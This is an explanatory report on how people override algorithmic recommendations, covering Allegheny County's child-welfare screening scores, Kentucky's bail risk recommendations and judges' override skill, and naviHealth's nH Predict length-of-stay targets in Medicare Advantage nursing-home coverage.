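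The evidence is weak because there were only 41 calls. Neither difference was statistically significant at the researchers' threshold of 0.01, and the first had a p-value of 0.02.

If the effect is real, the approval rule may not be the cause. Ignoring a high score that turns out to be right could leave a child badly hurt, and everyone would know that the software had given a warning. A needless investigation distresses the family but rarely makes the news. In the override model, suppose the decision-maker's loss is 30 for wrongly leaving a child without an investigation and 10 for a needless investigation. For a high score, *O* is 30 and *F* is 10, so the decision-maker overrides only if the score is more than 75% likely to be wrong. For a low score, the losses are swapped and the threshold is 25%. Fear of blame alone could therefore make staff resist scores that are too low and accept scores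 that are too high. Adding an approval step with a burden of 4 would raise the high-score threshold only from 75% to 85%.

### Why the wrong scores did not mislead staff more

In laboratory studies, radiologists and medical students followed wrong advice much more readily than these call screeners seem to have. Fogliato and colleagues suggest several reasons, which they could not test with their data.

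The most convincing explanation is that staff had information the model lacked. They had heard the caller and could open the same records the software was misreading. A radiologist looking at a faint shadow, by contrast, has only the image the AI has already analysed. Staff also reviewed these records before running the tool. In a survey in early 2017, more than 60% of screeners said they rarely or never searched further after seeing a high score, often because they had already done so.

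That order resembles the decide-first procedure in the heart-sound experiment, which did not help participants catch a failing AI. But those participants had read that their AI was 96% accurate, while only half of the county's screeners were confident that their tool could assess risk. Nearly three quarters of the screeners occasionally saw a score that looked wrong to them, another 11% often did, and only 11% said they always used the score. Some of their apparent resistance to errors may therefore have been a general reluctance to rely on the tool, which would also make them ignore correct scores.

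Experience is a less likely explanation. Many of the screeners had learned the job before the tool existed, and Fogliato and colleagues wondered whether newer staff would cope as well. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) compared screeners who had handled at least 300 calls both before and after the tool arrived with those who had started later. The senior screeners recommended more investigations, and the newer ones followed the score more closely. But the study found no evidence that experience affected how well screeners compensated for the fault. Supervisors made the final decisions, so they may have hidden a difference by correcting some of the newer screeners' mistakes.

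Staff also had good reason to treat the score as one consideration among several. The score estimated a family's long-term risk, but staff had to decide whether a particular report needed an investigation, so a screener could think the score was accurate and still disagree with the recommendation. In the X-ray experiment, the AI and the radiologist had the same task, so when they disagreed, one of them was wrong.

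Finally, the errors were often small. Laboratory studies usually plant errors that reverse the right answer, but a fault that changes a score from 14 to 12 should hardly affect a sensible decision. Even the calls that lost their label mostly kept fairly high scores. The Allegheny County results are therefore encouraging about small errors, but they are weaker evidence of what would happen if a tool gave a child in serious danger a score of 2.

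Staff compensated for the errors without discovering their cause. According to Cheng and Chouldechova, the fault lasted until February 2019 and the screeners did not know about it. The county had a way for staff to report surprising scores, and its managers read monthly quality reports. The county later admitted that its original checks were inadequate and began developing software to flag unexpected changes in a model's inputs.

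### Overrides and racial disparities

By the end of 2017, 47% of Black children in the county had received a score of 15 or more, compared with 39% of white children. The model does not use race, but it uses records that are correlated with race, such as jail bookings.

Fogliato and colleagues compared what staff did with what would have happened if the county had simply investigated the highest-scoring calls.

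| | Calls involving Black children investigated | Other calls investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 68% | 59% | 9 points |
| Staff with the tool | 62% | 53% | 9 points |
| Tool alone (simulated) | 66% | 51% | 15 points |

Overrides thus produced a smaller racial gap than strictly following the score would have. Staff followed the score only loosely, so Black children's higher scores affected decisions less than they would have under an automatic rule. At the same score, staff were more likely to investigate a call involving a Black child, but this effect was smaller.

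Rittenhouse and colleagues reached a different conclusion about the tool itself. Using data from 2010 to 2020, they estimated that it narrowed the racial gap in investigations by 2.0 percentage points, or 19%. Among children with the same score, it narrowed the gap by 2.7 points, or 46%. The gap shrank most among children with the highest scores, by 8.8 points, or 83%, mainly because staff investigated more white children. Investigation is the default for most of these calls, so the researchers suggest that the approval rule played an important part. Two of the three researchers, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, disclose that they helped build the tool.

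The simulated comparison is consistent with this result, because overrides can produce a smaller gap than the tool alone while the tool produces a smaller gap than staff had without it. The two papers' findings differ on whether introducing the tool changed anything, but the difference may be slight. With about 23,600 calls, roughly half of them involving Black children, the margin of error on a change in the gap is about 2.5 points, so Fogliato and colleagues could easily have missed a change of 2 points. Their data also come from the period when the fault hid most of the labels. Rittenhouse and colleagues included later years and scored all calls with a newer version of the model.

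The approval rule could therefore reduce disparities if staff were overriding high scores more often for white families. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the extra investigations helped the white children involved, and Rittenhouse and colleagues make no claim about that. The model predicts removal from home, which is a decision by the child protection system and the courts and not a direct measure of abuse.

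### Scores that teams could see only in the morning

A county in the western United States introduced a similar score in December 2021 without a default or approval rule. Teams of up to four people met for an hour in the morning or afternoon to discuss up to four reports of abuse or neglect. Because of a technical limitation, the software could display the score only in the morning. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) used this difference to study the effect of seeing a score.

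The reported effects were modest. Teams with access to the score investigated fewer low-risk reports but no more high-risk ones, and they sent more of the families they investigated to a less formal type of assessment. These effects faded over time, even though teams consulted the score more often. The display itself also had some influence, as teams were more likely to investigate reports just above the boundary where the colour changed from orange to red than reports just below it. Most other colour boundaries had no effect.

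The comparison is much weaker than it sounds. After the tool arrived, morning teams investigated 48% of reports and afternoon teams 37%, although the average risk score was 11 in both groups. The researchers can't tell whether the tool caused any of this difference without knowing how large it was before, and the timestamps were too unreliable to separate morning from afternoon meetings throughout the study. They acknowledge that this prevented a simple before-and-after comparison of the two groups, the design their main estimates are supposed to rest on. Some of the estimates also change direction depending on how the researchers define use of the tool. The paper is better evidence that the score did not transform decisions than that it improved them.

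Haim and Vaithianathan describe a dilemma for agencies. A risk score may have little effect if staff are free to ignore it, but giving it more effect requires a rule. They suggest that agencies could investigate every high-risk report unless the team overrides this default and gives its reasons. Allegheny County already had a similar rule and found that it changed few decisions. Haim and Vaithianathan also expect group discussion to protect against automation bias. It may, but adding a second crew member did not reduce errors in Skitka's flight simulator.

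### The price of a further review

Requiring approval brings a second person into a decision even if the first person doesn't want one. Reviewers can also ask for a second opinion voluntarily, but they do so much less often when it has a cost. SUCCESS's *Why Treating AI Like an Employee Backfires at Work* (2026) reports an experiment in which 98% of managers in the control group requested an additional review when it was free, and 45% did when it had a cost.

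In the original study, *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (2026), Wiles, Hsu and colleagues asked 1,261 managers in human resources and finance to check and sign off on five job descriptions or budget documents containing planted errors. They randomly assigned the managers to be told that the documents came from an AI tool, an "AI employee" or a human employee. The documents were the same in every group.

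The fall from 98% to 45% is large but hard to interpret, because SUCCESS does not say what the review cost or whether the researchers randomly assigned the price. The figures do not show whether the 45% were the managers who most needed help. A price could usefully discourage requests from managers who had already found all the errors, or it could lead others to approve documents they had doubts about. In the model, the price works like the override burden *k*, except that it applies to the decision to check further, before the reviewer has settled on an answer.

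People may also rely on free reviews instead of checking for themselves. Among managers whose companies already listed AI agents on their organisation charts, those who believed an AI employee had written the documents caught 7 percentage points fewer errors than those who believed an AI tool had. Their requests for further review were 22 points higher. They also held themselves less responsible for the work and the AI more responsible. Wiles and colleagues found no significant effect of the label in the full sample, and only 23% of the managers worked at companies that listed AI agents, so this result needs replication.

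SUCCESS advises companies to make second reviews free. Managers would then have no reason to suppress a doubt to save money. But if 98% of managers ask for a review, the second reviewer can no longer tell from a request which documents worried the first reviewer.

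## Kentucky judges given a recommendation to release

Making investigation the default for the highest scores changed few decisions in Allegheny County. Kentucky's legislature created a similar default for bail in 2011, and it had a larger effect at first. Judges there could already hear a computed risk prediction for each defendant, so researchers can estimate the effect of adding a recommendation.

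### The score and the 2011 law

After an arrest in Kentucky, an officer of the state's pretrial agency interviews the defendant, calculates a risk score and phones a judge, who takes a few minutes to decide whether to require money for release. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes the formula that officers used from March 2011 to June 2013, which had 12 yes-or-no questions. A new charge while another case was pending added seven points, more than any other answer. An earlier failure to appear in court, misdemeanour convictions and a history of drug or alcohol abuse each added two points.

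Totals of 0 to 5 were low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. A defendant with all four of these risk factors and no others scored 13, which was moderate. An earlier felony conviction would have added one point and moved the defendant to high risk. Officers told judges the risk level but not the points.

Kentucky's *House Bill 463*, which took effect on 8 June 2011, was meant to reduce the cost of jailing people. From then on, when a defendant was rated low or moderate risk, the judge received a recommendation to release them without requiring money, which Albright calls lenient bail. Judges received no recommendation for high-risk defendants.

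The same prediction could have been used with a different cut-off. About 90% of cases fell below the 14-point cut-off, although judges had been granting lenient bail in only 32%. Albright calculates that a cut-off of 4 points would have matched the judges' existing practice.

### What a judge had to record

The law's wording is stronger than a recommendation. Under its bail section, *Pretrial release and bail options* (2011), a court "shall order" the release of a low-risk defendant and "shall release" a moderate-risk one, but the court decides how risky the defendant is. As first enacted, the section did not mention the computed risk assessment. The later text published by FindLaw (2025) requires courts to consider the assessment, but not to accept it. A judge who thought a defendant rated "moderate" was dangerous could therefore still require money bail.

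The bail section required a written order only when a judge denied release under a separate scheme that credited defendants with $100 toward their bail for each day in jail. In *Pretrial Release and HB463*, a guide for public defenders, Preston (2011) writes that judges also had to give written reasons for denying a defendant the benefit of a new cap on bail for many misdemeanours, or for refusing release on certain drug charges. Under the stricter reading in Kentucky Pretrial Services' *Pretrial Reform in Kentucky* (2013), a judge had to document a flight risk or danger before requiring money from any low- or moderate-risk defendant.

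According to Albright, judges in practice only had to say a few words to the officer on the phone, such as "flight risk", to override the recommendation. A bill introduced in the Kentucky General Assembly in 2015 would have required a written finding with reasons specific to the defendant, which suggests that the existing law did not. The Intercept (2020) reports that nobody oversaw how judges used the scores and that ignoring them carried no penalty. Overriding therefore took even less effort than in the antibiotic trial, where clinicians had to type a reason that colleagues could read.

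### Separating the recommendation from the prediction

Albright tests two theories. If a recommendation affects decisions only by informing judges of a defendant's risk, the new law should have changed nothing, because judges could already hear the risk level. If it makes a mistaken release less harmful to the judge, lenient bail should have become more common below the cut-off and stayed the same above it.

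The simplest test compares low- and moderate-risk cases before and after June 2011, using high-risk cases to estimate what would have happened without the recommendation. Across more than 130,000 cases, the rate of lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points relative to the high-risk group, an increase of about half over the starting rate of 31%.

A narrower test compares defendants on either side of the cut-off. Those with 13 and 14 points had almost the same predicted risk, but only those with 13 received the recommendation. The two groups also differed in their risk label and in how many had felony convictions. Both differences existed before the law changed, so Albright takes the gap in how often the two groups received lenient bail after the change and subtracts the gap from before it.

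| Boundary | Gap in lenient bail before June 2011 | Gap afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate and high risk (recommendation on one side only after June 2011) | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Low and moderate risk (same recommendation on both sides) | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |

Only 16% of defendants with 14 points received lenient bail, so a change of 6.2 points is an increase of about 40%.

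That figure may be too high, because the law also made the risk level a compulsory part of the phone call. Some judges may have started hearing "moderate" or "high" for the first time in June 2011. Albright estimates how many did by using the boundary between low and moderate risk. The recommendation is the same on both sides of that boundary, so the gap in bail decisions there should reflect only the label. Before the law, the gap was 80% as large as afterwards (7.9 divided by 9.9), which suggests that judges were already using the levels in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the other 20% gives an effect of 4.6 to 6.2 points, or 30–40% more lenient bail decisions in marginal cases.

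### How secure the estimate is

The range depends heavily on the 80%. If judges had used the levels in only half of cases before the law, the same calculation would put the bottom of the range at about zero. The 80% is uncertain because the earlier gap comes from less than three months of data. Stevenson and Doleac (2018), who studied the same reform, write that Kentucky's courts had not used the risk tools consistently before 2011.

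Another of Albright's checks avoids this problem by looking only at people arrested for misdemeanours who scored zero. A judge hardly needs a label to see that such a defendant is low risk, yet the rate of lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%. This is good evidence that the law did more than inform judges of the risk level. However, the new cap on misdemeanour bail may have contributed to the rise, since a judge who can demand only a small sum has less reason to demand any.

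Albright also excluded offences for which the law required police to issue a citation instead of making an arrest, so that a change in who was arrested would not look like a change in judges' behaviour. Adding or removing other control variables barely changed the results.

None of this shows whether the additional lenient decisions were right. Kentucky Pretrial Services reported that court appearance and public safety rates stayed about the same after the reform. That is mildly reassuring, but the evidence is a simple before-and-after comparison by the agency that ran the programme.

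### Differences by race

In the 2024 version of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, which put the effect in marginal cases at 50%, Albright found that the recommendation helped Black defendants less than white defendants with identical scores. The 2025 version does not include this analysis. The gap arose mainly because judges who handled more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation. A rule that looks the same for everyone can therefore widen a racial gap if judges follow it more in some places than in others.

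The Intercept describes a 2019 study that found judges were more likely to override a moderate score and require cash bail from Black defendants than from white ones. Stevenson told The Intercept that judges interpreted "moderate" as low risk for white defendants and as a sign of higher risk for Black defendants. If the racial gap arises between courts, the state could concentrate on the courts that rarely follow the recommendation, but if individual judges read the label differently by race, each judge's decisions need checking.

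### The cover argument

Albright's explanation for the main result is that the recommendation gave judges cover. The argument has four steps.

1. A release that goes wrong is visible, but an unnecessary detention is not. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, describes a man arrested in Kentucky on drug, traffic and gun charges who could not pay bail of $7,500 and spent 83 days in jail before his trial. Nobody can find out whether he would have come to court if the judge had released him.
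2. Judges want to avoid blame for visible mistakes. Kentucky's judges have to win elections, and Stevenson and Doleac cite evidence that judges elsewhere pass harsher sentences as an election approaches.
3. A recommendation to release shares the blame. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can say that the legislature recommended the release. Albright cites a report that New York judges routinely said they released people only "because the law forced them to".
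4. Release therefore becomes less costly for the judge, who will grant it to some defendants who would previously have had to pay.

As in the earlier model of overrides, a recommendation can change a judge's decision without changing the judge's beliefs. Suppose requiring money carries an expected penalty of 8 for the judge, such as criticism for filling the jail, and a release that goes wrong carries a penalty of 40. The judge will release anyone whose chance of misconduct is below 8/40, or 20%. If the recommendation reduces the penalty for a bad release to 32, the limit rises to 8/32, or 25%.

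The effect should reverse when the recommendation is harsh, because a judge who releases someone against it has nobody to share the blame with. Albright mentions a district attorney in Milwaukee who faced calls for removal after a defendant released on low bail killed people. Critics complained that the bail was inconsistent with the risk assessment.

Judges can also choose when to use a risk score to protect themselves from criticism. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts, found that they cited scores selectively to justify punitive decisions. For example, a judge who wants to detain two defendants can cite one's high score and not mention the other's low score.

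### Information, legal duty or habit

The Kentucky data show that judges' decisions changed, but do not measure what judges feared. Albright's design makes it unlikely that the recommendation changed decisions merely by revealing the risk level. The recommendation could still have given judges other information. The label "moderate" ranks a defendant as riskier than some and safer than others, but does not indicate how likely they are to miss court. Judges could have taken a recommendation to release as a sign that moderate-risk defendants were safer in absolute terms than they had assumed. This is less plausible for people with no points and a minor charge, whom judges already regarded as safe.

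Legal duty is a stronger alternative explanation. Under the statute, courts "shall" release these defendants, and a conscientious judge might have complied even if nobody would blame them for a bad release. But judges still required money bail in many of the cases the statute covered, so most did not treat it as binding.

The recommendation may also have worked as a default. To override it, a judge has to give a reason, even if only "flight risk", and a judge with no particular reason may find it easier to agree. In the model of override costs, this requirement would slightly raise the burden *k*, whereas the cover provided by the recommendation lowers the loss from a mistaken release.

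If judges follow the recommendation because it protects them from blame, it should matter most to those who face an election soon. If they follow it out of legal duty, the election calendar should make little difference. If they follow it to avoid having to give a reason for overriding it, its effect should shrink when they can override without giving one. Albright's comparison of cases above and below a cut-off cannot show which explanation is right, because all three predict more lenient bail below the cut-off.

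### Whether the public grants cover

A survey experiment tested the third step of the argument, that a recommendation takes some of the blame off the judge. The 2,765 participants, all American adults, read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian while driving drunk again. In some versions the judge decided alone, and in others an algorithm, a probation officer or both had recommended either probation or prison. Participants rated how much they blamed the judge.

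Following the algorithm's recommendation of probation did not protect the judge from blame. Participants blamed the judge slightly more than when there was no advice, by 9% of the length of the scale. When the algorithm had recommended prison and the judge ignored it, blame was about 6% higher than with no advice. The difference between following and ignoring the algorithm was not significant. Participants did blame the algorithm for its bad advice, but this did not reduce the blame they placed on the judge.

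A second experiment with 1,423 people found differences in the same directions, but they were too small to be statistically significant. Participants thought that a judge who had followed the algorithm should have relied more on their own judgment, which may explain why agreeing with it did not protect the judge from blame. People with high trust in experts blamed the judge more for ignoring the advice than people with low trust did.

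These results count against the cover argument as a description of public opinion. They also differ from those of the experiment on chemotherapy doses, in which American adults judged a doctor more favourably for following an AI. People may expect judges, more than doctors, to decide for themselves.

The argument could still be right about Kentucky, because judges act on the blame they expect and may be mistaken about voters. The algorithm in the survey also had no authority over the judge, whereas a Kentucky judge could point to a law that the state's House had first passed by 97 votes to 2. An experiment could test whether this difference matters by attributing the same recommendation to an algorithm in one version and to a statute in another.

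### Judges who ignored the recommendation

Judges often did not follow the recommendation. Stevenson and Doleac calculate that if they always had, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial would have risen by 37 percentage points. It rose by only four, from 63% to 67%, and within a couple of years it had fallen below its level before the reform.

This is much smaller than Albright's 15-point rise because Albright counts decisions not to require money, while Stevenson and Doleac count people who got out of jail, including those who paid. Many defendants who received lenient bail would otherwise have paid to get out. If the two estimates covered the same cases, only about a quarter of the additional lenient decisions would have released someone who would otherwise have stayed in jail.

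The difference between being released and being released without having to pay also explains why Kentucky Pretrial Services could conclude in 2013 that "judges are following the recommendations of the pretrial officer". It cited the release of 85% of low-risk and 67% of moderate-risk defendants in 2011. But according to Stevenson and Doleac, the median judge released only 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money, and so overrode the recommendation about two thirds of the time. Some judges followed it in more than 70% of cases and others almost never. *Justice on a Budget*, an article on the Kentucky Law Journal's website, gives an example from 2018, when 17% of defendants in Boyd County were released without paying, compared with 65% in neighbouring Lawrence County.

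In June 2011, Preston warned that courts that kept their old detention practices would be violating the law or bending it to fit those practices, and urged defence lawyers to appeal often. The Intercept reports that more than half of the reform's initial benefit had disappeared by the start of 2016.

Albright's data end in June 2013, so they cannot show whether the effect on lenient bail faded in the same way. A lasting decline in the effect would be hard to explain with the simplest version of the cover argument, because the law and the protection it supposedly offered remained. Judges may have found the protection weaker than they had hoped, which would fit the survey results. They may also have tried to comply with the new law at first and then returned to their habits.

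Stevenson and Doleac emphasise judicial elections. They contrast Kentucky with New Jersey, where jail populations fell sharply after a reform that also included a risk assessment. New Jersey's judges are appointed by the governor, and two successive governors supported the change. A comparison of two states with different laws is weak evidence, but it suggests that the cover a recommendation gives judges may matter less than whether the people who control their careers want more releases.

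Kentucky is not unusual in this respect. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed research on risk assessment tools in criminal courts and concluded that the tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial release and sentencing decisions and are often overridden.

### Which judges improve on the algorithm

Frequent overrides would be welcome if judges had information the algorithm lacked. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, examined this in a large mid-Atlantic city where an algorithm recommends release or detention. For each judge, they compared the share of released defendants who missed court or were rearrested with the share expected if the algorithm had chosen whom to release, at the same release rate. Holding the release rate fixed means a judge does not look worse simply for being more lenient.

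Angelova and colleagues had to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released. The city assigned judges to cases more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants, and the outcomes of people released by lenient judges indicate roughly how those detained by strict judges would have behaved. The researchers extrapolated from this pattern to estimate the misconduct rate among everyone below a given risk score. The estimates depend on that extrapolation, but other methods of extrapolating gave similar results.

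Overrides made decisions worse on average, raising misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

It would be hard to tell the two groups apart by how often they agreed with the algorithm, because they overrode it about equally often, at similar risk scores and for similar defendants. They also had similar demographics, political affiliations and years of experience, but the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

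The difference seems to come from how judges used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. That case contained almost no information about the next defendant, but it would have reminded the judge how it looks when a release goes wrong.

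### Rules that treat all overrides alike

A rule that makes every override harder would restrain judges whose overrides tend to improve decisions as well as those whose overrides tend to make them worse. Suppose that ten judges each make 100 overrides. For nine of them, 40 overrides improve on the algorithm's decision and 60 make it worse, while the reverse is true for the tenth. A new form that halved each judge's good and bad overrides alike would lead to ten more right decisions by each of the nine judges and ten fewer by the tenth, a net gain of 80. Exempting the tenth judge would raise the gain to 90.

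A uniform restriction can be worthwhile where most overrides are poor, even though it wastes the skill of the best reviewers. But the same form would bring no net benefit in a court where five of the ten judges were skilled, because the gains and losses would cancel out. Angelova and colleagues conclude that there may be no single correct policy for human oversight, since a policy's effect depends on how well the reviewers predict.

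To treat judges differently, a court would need to know which ones are skilled, and it cannot learn this from override rates. It would need outcomes from many cases per judge, assigned without regard to difficulty. Even then, some average judges would look skilled by chance. Angelova and colleagues suggest training judges to focus on the most relevant facts that the algorithm leaves out, such as whether a defendant can afford bail. This would not require ranking judges, but they did not test it.

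However, neither training in prediction nor a more accurate score would prevent every override. A Kentucky judge could accept that a defendant was moderate risk and still think that moderate-risk defendants should have to pay bail. Many overrides may have reflected this kind of disagreement about how much risk justifies keeping someone in jail, because the legislature had set its cut-off far above the judges' own.

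## Insurance case managers held to an algorithm's predicted length of stay

Former case managers at naviHealth, an American company that manages nursing-home care for health insurers, say that departing from an algorithm's predicted length of stay put their jobs at risk, whereas Kentucky's judges could ignore a recommendation without penalty. The company denies that the algorithm decides who gets care. Patients have sued two of the insurers that used it.

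The patients belong to Medicare Advantage plans, private versions of Medicare, the public health insurance for Americans who are over 65 or disabled. The government pays the insurers a fixed monthly amount for each member, so they save money when a patient leaves a nursing home sooner, according to KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*. UnitedHealth Group, which owns the largest of these insurers, bought naviHealth in 2020. UnitedHealth renamed the company Home & Community Care in 2024, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. naviHealth has also worked for rival insurers, including Humana.

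### From prediction to coverage decision

Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT investigated naviHealth in four 2023 articles, collected on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. The articles describe how the company's algorithm, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will stay. UnitedHealth Group describes the later steps in its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a court filing supported by sworn statements from two senior naviHealth employees.

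1. A case manager, usually a nurse or therapist, enters the patient's diagnosis, other illnesses, living situation and abilities, such as how much help the patient needs to eat with a spoon.
2. nH Predict compares the patient with similar people in a database of six million and estimates the length of stay, the hours of therapy and the discharge date.
3. The case manager uses the estimate to help schedule reviews. At each review, the case manager either approves more days or refers the case to a naviHealth physician.
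4. The physician decides whether the patient still meets Medicare's criteria. Only a physician can refuse further coverage.
5. If the physician refuses, the insurer stops paying. The patient can appeal, first to an outside contractor and eventually to a judge.

The accounts differ on how much power case managers had to override nH Predict by approving days beyond the predicted date. According to the sworn statements, case managers can approve further days themselves, but former case managers told Ross and Herman that the company refused most of their requests for extensions.

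nH Predict estimates how long similar patients stayed, which is not the same as how long this patient needs care. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in algorithms, told STAT that past stays also depended on whether patients had family support or could afford to pay. A patient may therefore still qualify for coverage on the predicted discharge date even if the prediction was a good estimate of the average stay. The estimate becomes a recommendation to stop paying only if the company treats the date as a goal.

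### What the 1% target allowed

According to internal documents that Ross and Herman obtained, naviHealth aimed in 2022 to keep patients' stays within 3% of the length nH Predict projected. For 2023, it narrowed the target to less than 1%.

One patient described in the articles, a man in his 80s with a broken shoulder and heart failure, had a predicted stay of 17 days. One per cent of that is about four hours. The 2022 target would have allowed about 12 hours.

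However, the target applied to a case manager's patients as a group. The man's case manager had 27 patients. If each had a predicted stay of 17 days, the total would be 459 days, and 1% of that is about 4.6 days. One patient staying an extra week would push the group over the limit unless others left early.

The 2023 target also counted short stays, such as those of patients who soon went back to hospital. If a patient predicted to stay 17 days returned to hospital after three, the 14 unused days would improve the case manager's figures and could be used for other patients.

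Chance would affect these figures too. Suppose nH Predict is right on average, but individual stays vary around its predictions with a standard deviation of eight days. A case manager with 27 patients would then exceed the 1% limit about 46% of the time, even if every patient stayed exactly as long as necessary. With 300 patients over a year, the probability of exceeding it would be about 36%. Across 100,000 patients, it would be close to zero.

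A naviHealth spokesperson told STAT that the target was based on company-wide data and was one of several performance measures. A 1% limit makes more statistical sense for a whole company than for one employee. But one of the internal documents listed it among an individual case manager's goals, and a presentation tracked case managers' monthly performance against it. They stayed within the limit in early 2023 but went over it that summer, so it did not stop all extensions.

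### What the evidence shows

The evidence for the accusations against naviHealth varies greatly in strength. Besides the STAT articles, the main sources are the *Class Action Complaint* (2023) that the estates of Gene Lokken and Dale Tetzloff filed against UnitedHealth, and the *Order* (2026) from the US District Court for the District of Minnesota on which documents UnitedHealth must hand over.

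| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| naviHealth set targets of 3% and then 1% | Internal documents; the company confirmed the 1% target |
| Case managers who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal | Former employees |
| Appeals reverse more than 90% of denials | The complaint, "upon information and belief" |
| UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after hospital more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict | A 2024 report by US Senate staff, cited by the court |
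| nH Predict decides coverage in place of physicians | Alleged in the lawsuits and denied by UnitedHealth; the court left the question open in March 2026 |

The best-documented dismissal is that of Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist fired by naviHealth in 2023. Lynch said the reasons included missing both the length-of-stay target and paperwork deadlines. The Senate figure is stronger evidence that denials rose than that the algorithm caused the rise, because naviHealth took over the reviews when UnitedHealth started using nH Predict.

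UnitedHealth told STAT that physicians base refusals on Medicare's criteria, "not a tool or a performance goal". One of the sworn statements says that naviHealth does not use nH Predict to deny care, but that until May 2023 staff ran an nH Predict report whenever they referred a request for nursing-home admission to a physician. The prediction was therefore part of the process, though this doesn't show that physicians relied on it.

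At least one physician did cite a prediction. In 2019, nH Predict estimated that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would need a stay of 16.6 days. Two days before her insurer stopped paying, a naviHealth physician mentioned this figure in arguing that she no longer qualified for coverage. According to medical notes, she was in severe pain and could not dress herself. A federal judge later called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative". At the time of the denial, UnitedHealth had not yet bought naviHealth, and Walter had a different insurer.

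Judges have not always sided with patients. KFF Health News describes Judith Sullivan, who could walk only a few feet when UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for her nursing home care. A judge upheld the decision, although the company sent nobody to the hearing.

### How a target can empty the right to override

A case manager who is allowed to approve more days may still have good reason not to. In the model of override costs, let *p* be the chance that a patient needs to stay beyond the predicted date, and let *F* and *O* both be 10. While the case manager has days to spare, *k* is zero and the threshold for an extension is 0.5. Once those days are used up, another extension means missing the target. If missing it raises *k* to 12, the threshold becomes 22/20, or 1.1. Since *p* can't exceed 1, the case manager will refuse an extension even for a patient who is certain to need one.

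Requiring a form or a supervisor's approval makes every override about equally difficult, but a length-of-stay target makes it harder or easier to help one patient depending on how many days the others have already used. Two identical patients could receive different decisions because one came up for review earlier in the month.

Case managers may also lose little personally by following a wrong prediction. In the Kentucky cases, unnecessary detentions were not visible, unlike bad releases. At naviHealth, managers could see each extra day in the monthly figures but might never hear about a patient who went home too early.

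There is a case for limiting extra days. Ross and Herman report that nursing homes have long profited from keeping patients longer than necessary, and one former case manager supported using the algorithm because patients generally want to go home and face fewer infections there. A limit could also lead case managers to save extra days for the patients who need them most. But this works only if the total number of days allowed is roughly right, and naviHealth has published no study of nH Predict's accuracy.

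The physicians are supposed to protect patients when a case manager gives in to the target. But in 2021, case managers in at least two states complained that physicians were ending coverage for patients the case managers had marked as not ready to leave, including some who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor told them that one physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". naviHealth told STAT that it was unaware of these complaints and that it trains physicians to read the whole file.

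### Errors that nobody appeals

The "90% error rate" that many reports attribute to nH Predict comes from the complaint's claim that patients win more than 90% of appeals. Even if this is true, it doesn't mean that 90% of all denials are wrong, because patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. It is even weaker evidence of how many predictions are wrong.

The complaint also claims that only about 0.2% of patients appeal, but that figure comes from a study of Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, not Medicare Advantage. Potter (2026) reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that insurers across Medicare Advantage denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval of care in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of these denials and won more than 80% of the appeals.

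At those rates, 1,000 denials would lead to 120 appeals, of which at least 96 would succeed. Nobody would check the other 880 denials, so the share of all denials that were wrong could range from about 10%, if all 880 were right, to about 98%, if all were wrong. An insurer that counted only successful appeals as errors would report about 10% however many of the 880 were wrong.

Appeals are especially hard for people who are seriously ill. A manager at a New York hospice hospital told STAT that for some dying patients "the appeal outlasts the beneficiary". Patients who win may get only a few more days of coverage. Gloria Bent won two appeals for her husband, who was recovering from brain surgery, but naviHealth issued a third denial days later and she lost that appeal. One former case manager said a supervisor told her to request new medical records as soon as a patient won, so the review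 could restart. naviHealth said it may issue another denial because an obstacle to going home no longer exists, or because it disagrees with the contractor's ruling.

Appeals could also count against case managers. Lynch recalled a supervisor saying, "Your appeals are high." A case manager could have many appeals because of poor decisions or because they explain patients' rights clearly. The company said it asks about appeals to find out what patients still need.

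### The lawsuits against UnitedHealth and Humana

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because the federal Medicare Act overrides them. The claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith survived. UnitedHealth's plan documents promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions, so the remaining question is whether they did. The company says a physician signed off on each refusal. The court has not said whether a signature would be enough if the physician had just followed the prediction.

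The order of 9 March 2026 could produce better evidence about the target. It requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents going back to November 2017 on the evaluation, pay and discipline of case managers and physicians. These documents could show whether people lost their jobs for approving too many days. The company does not have to disclose nH Predict's source code or data.

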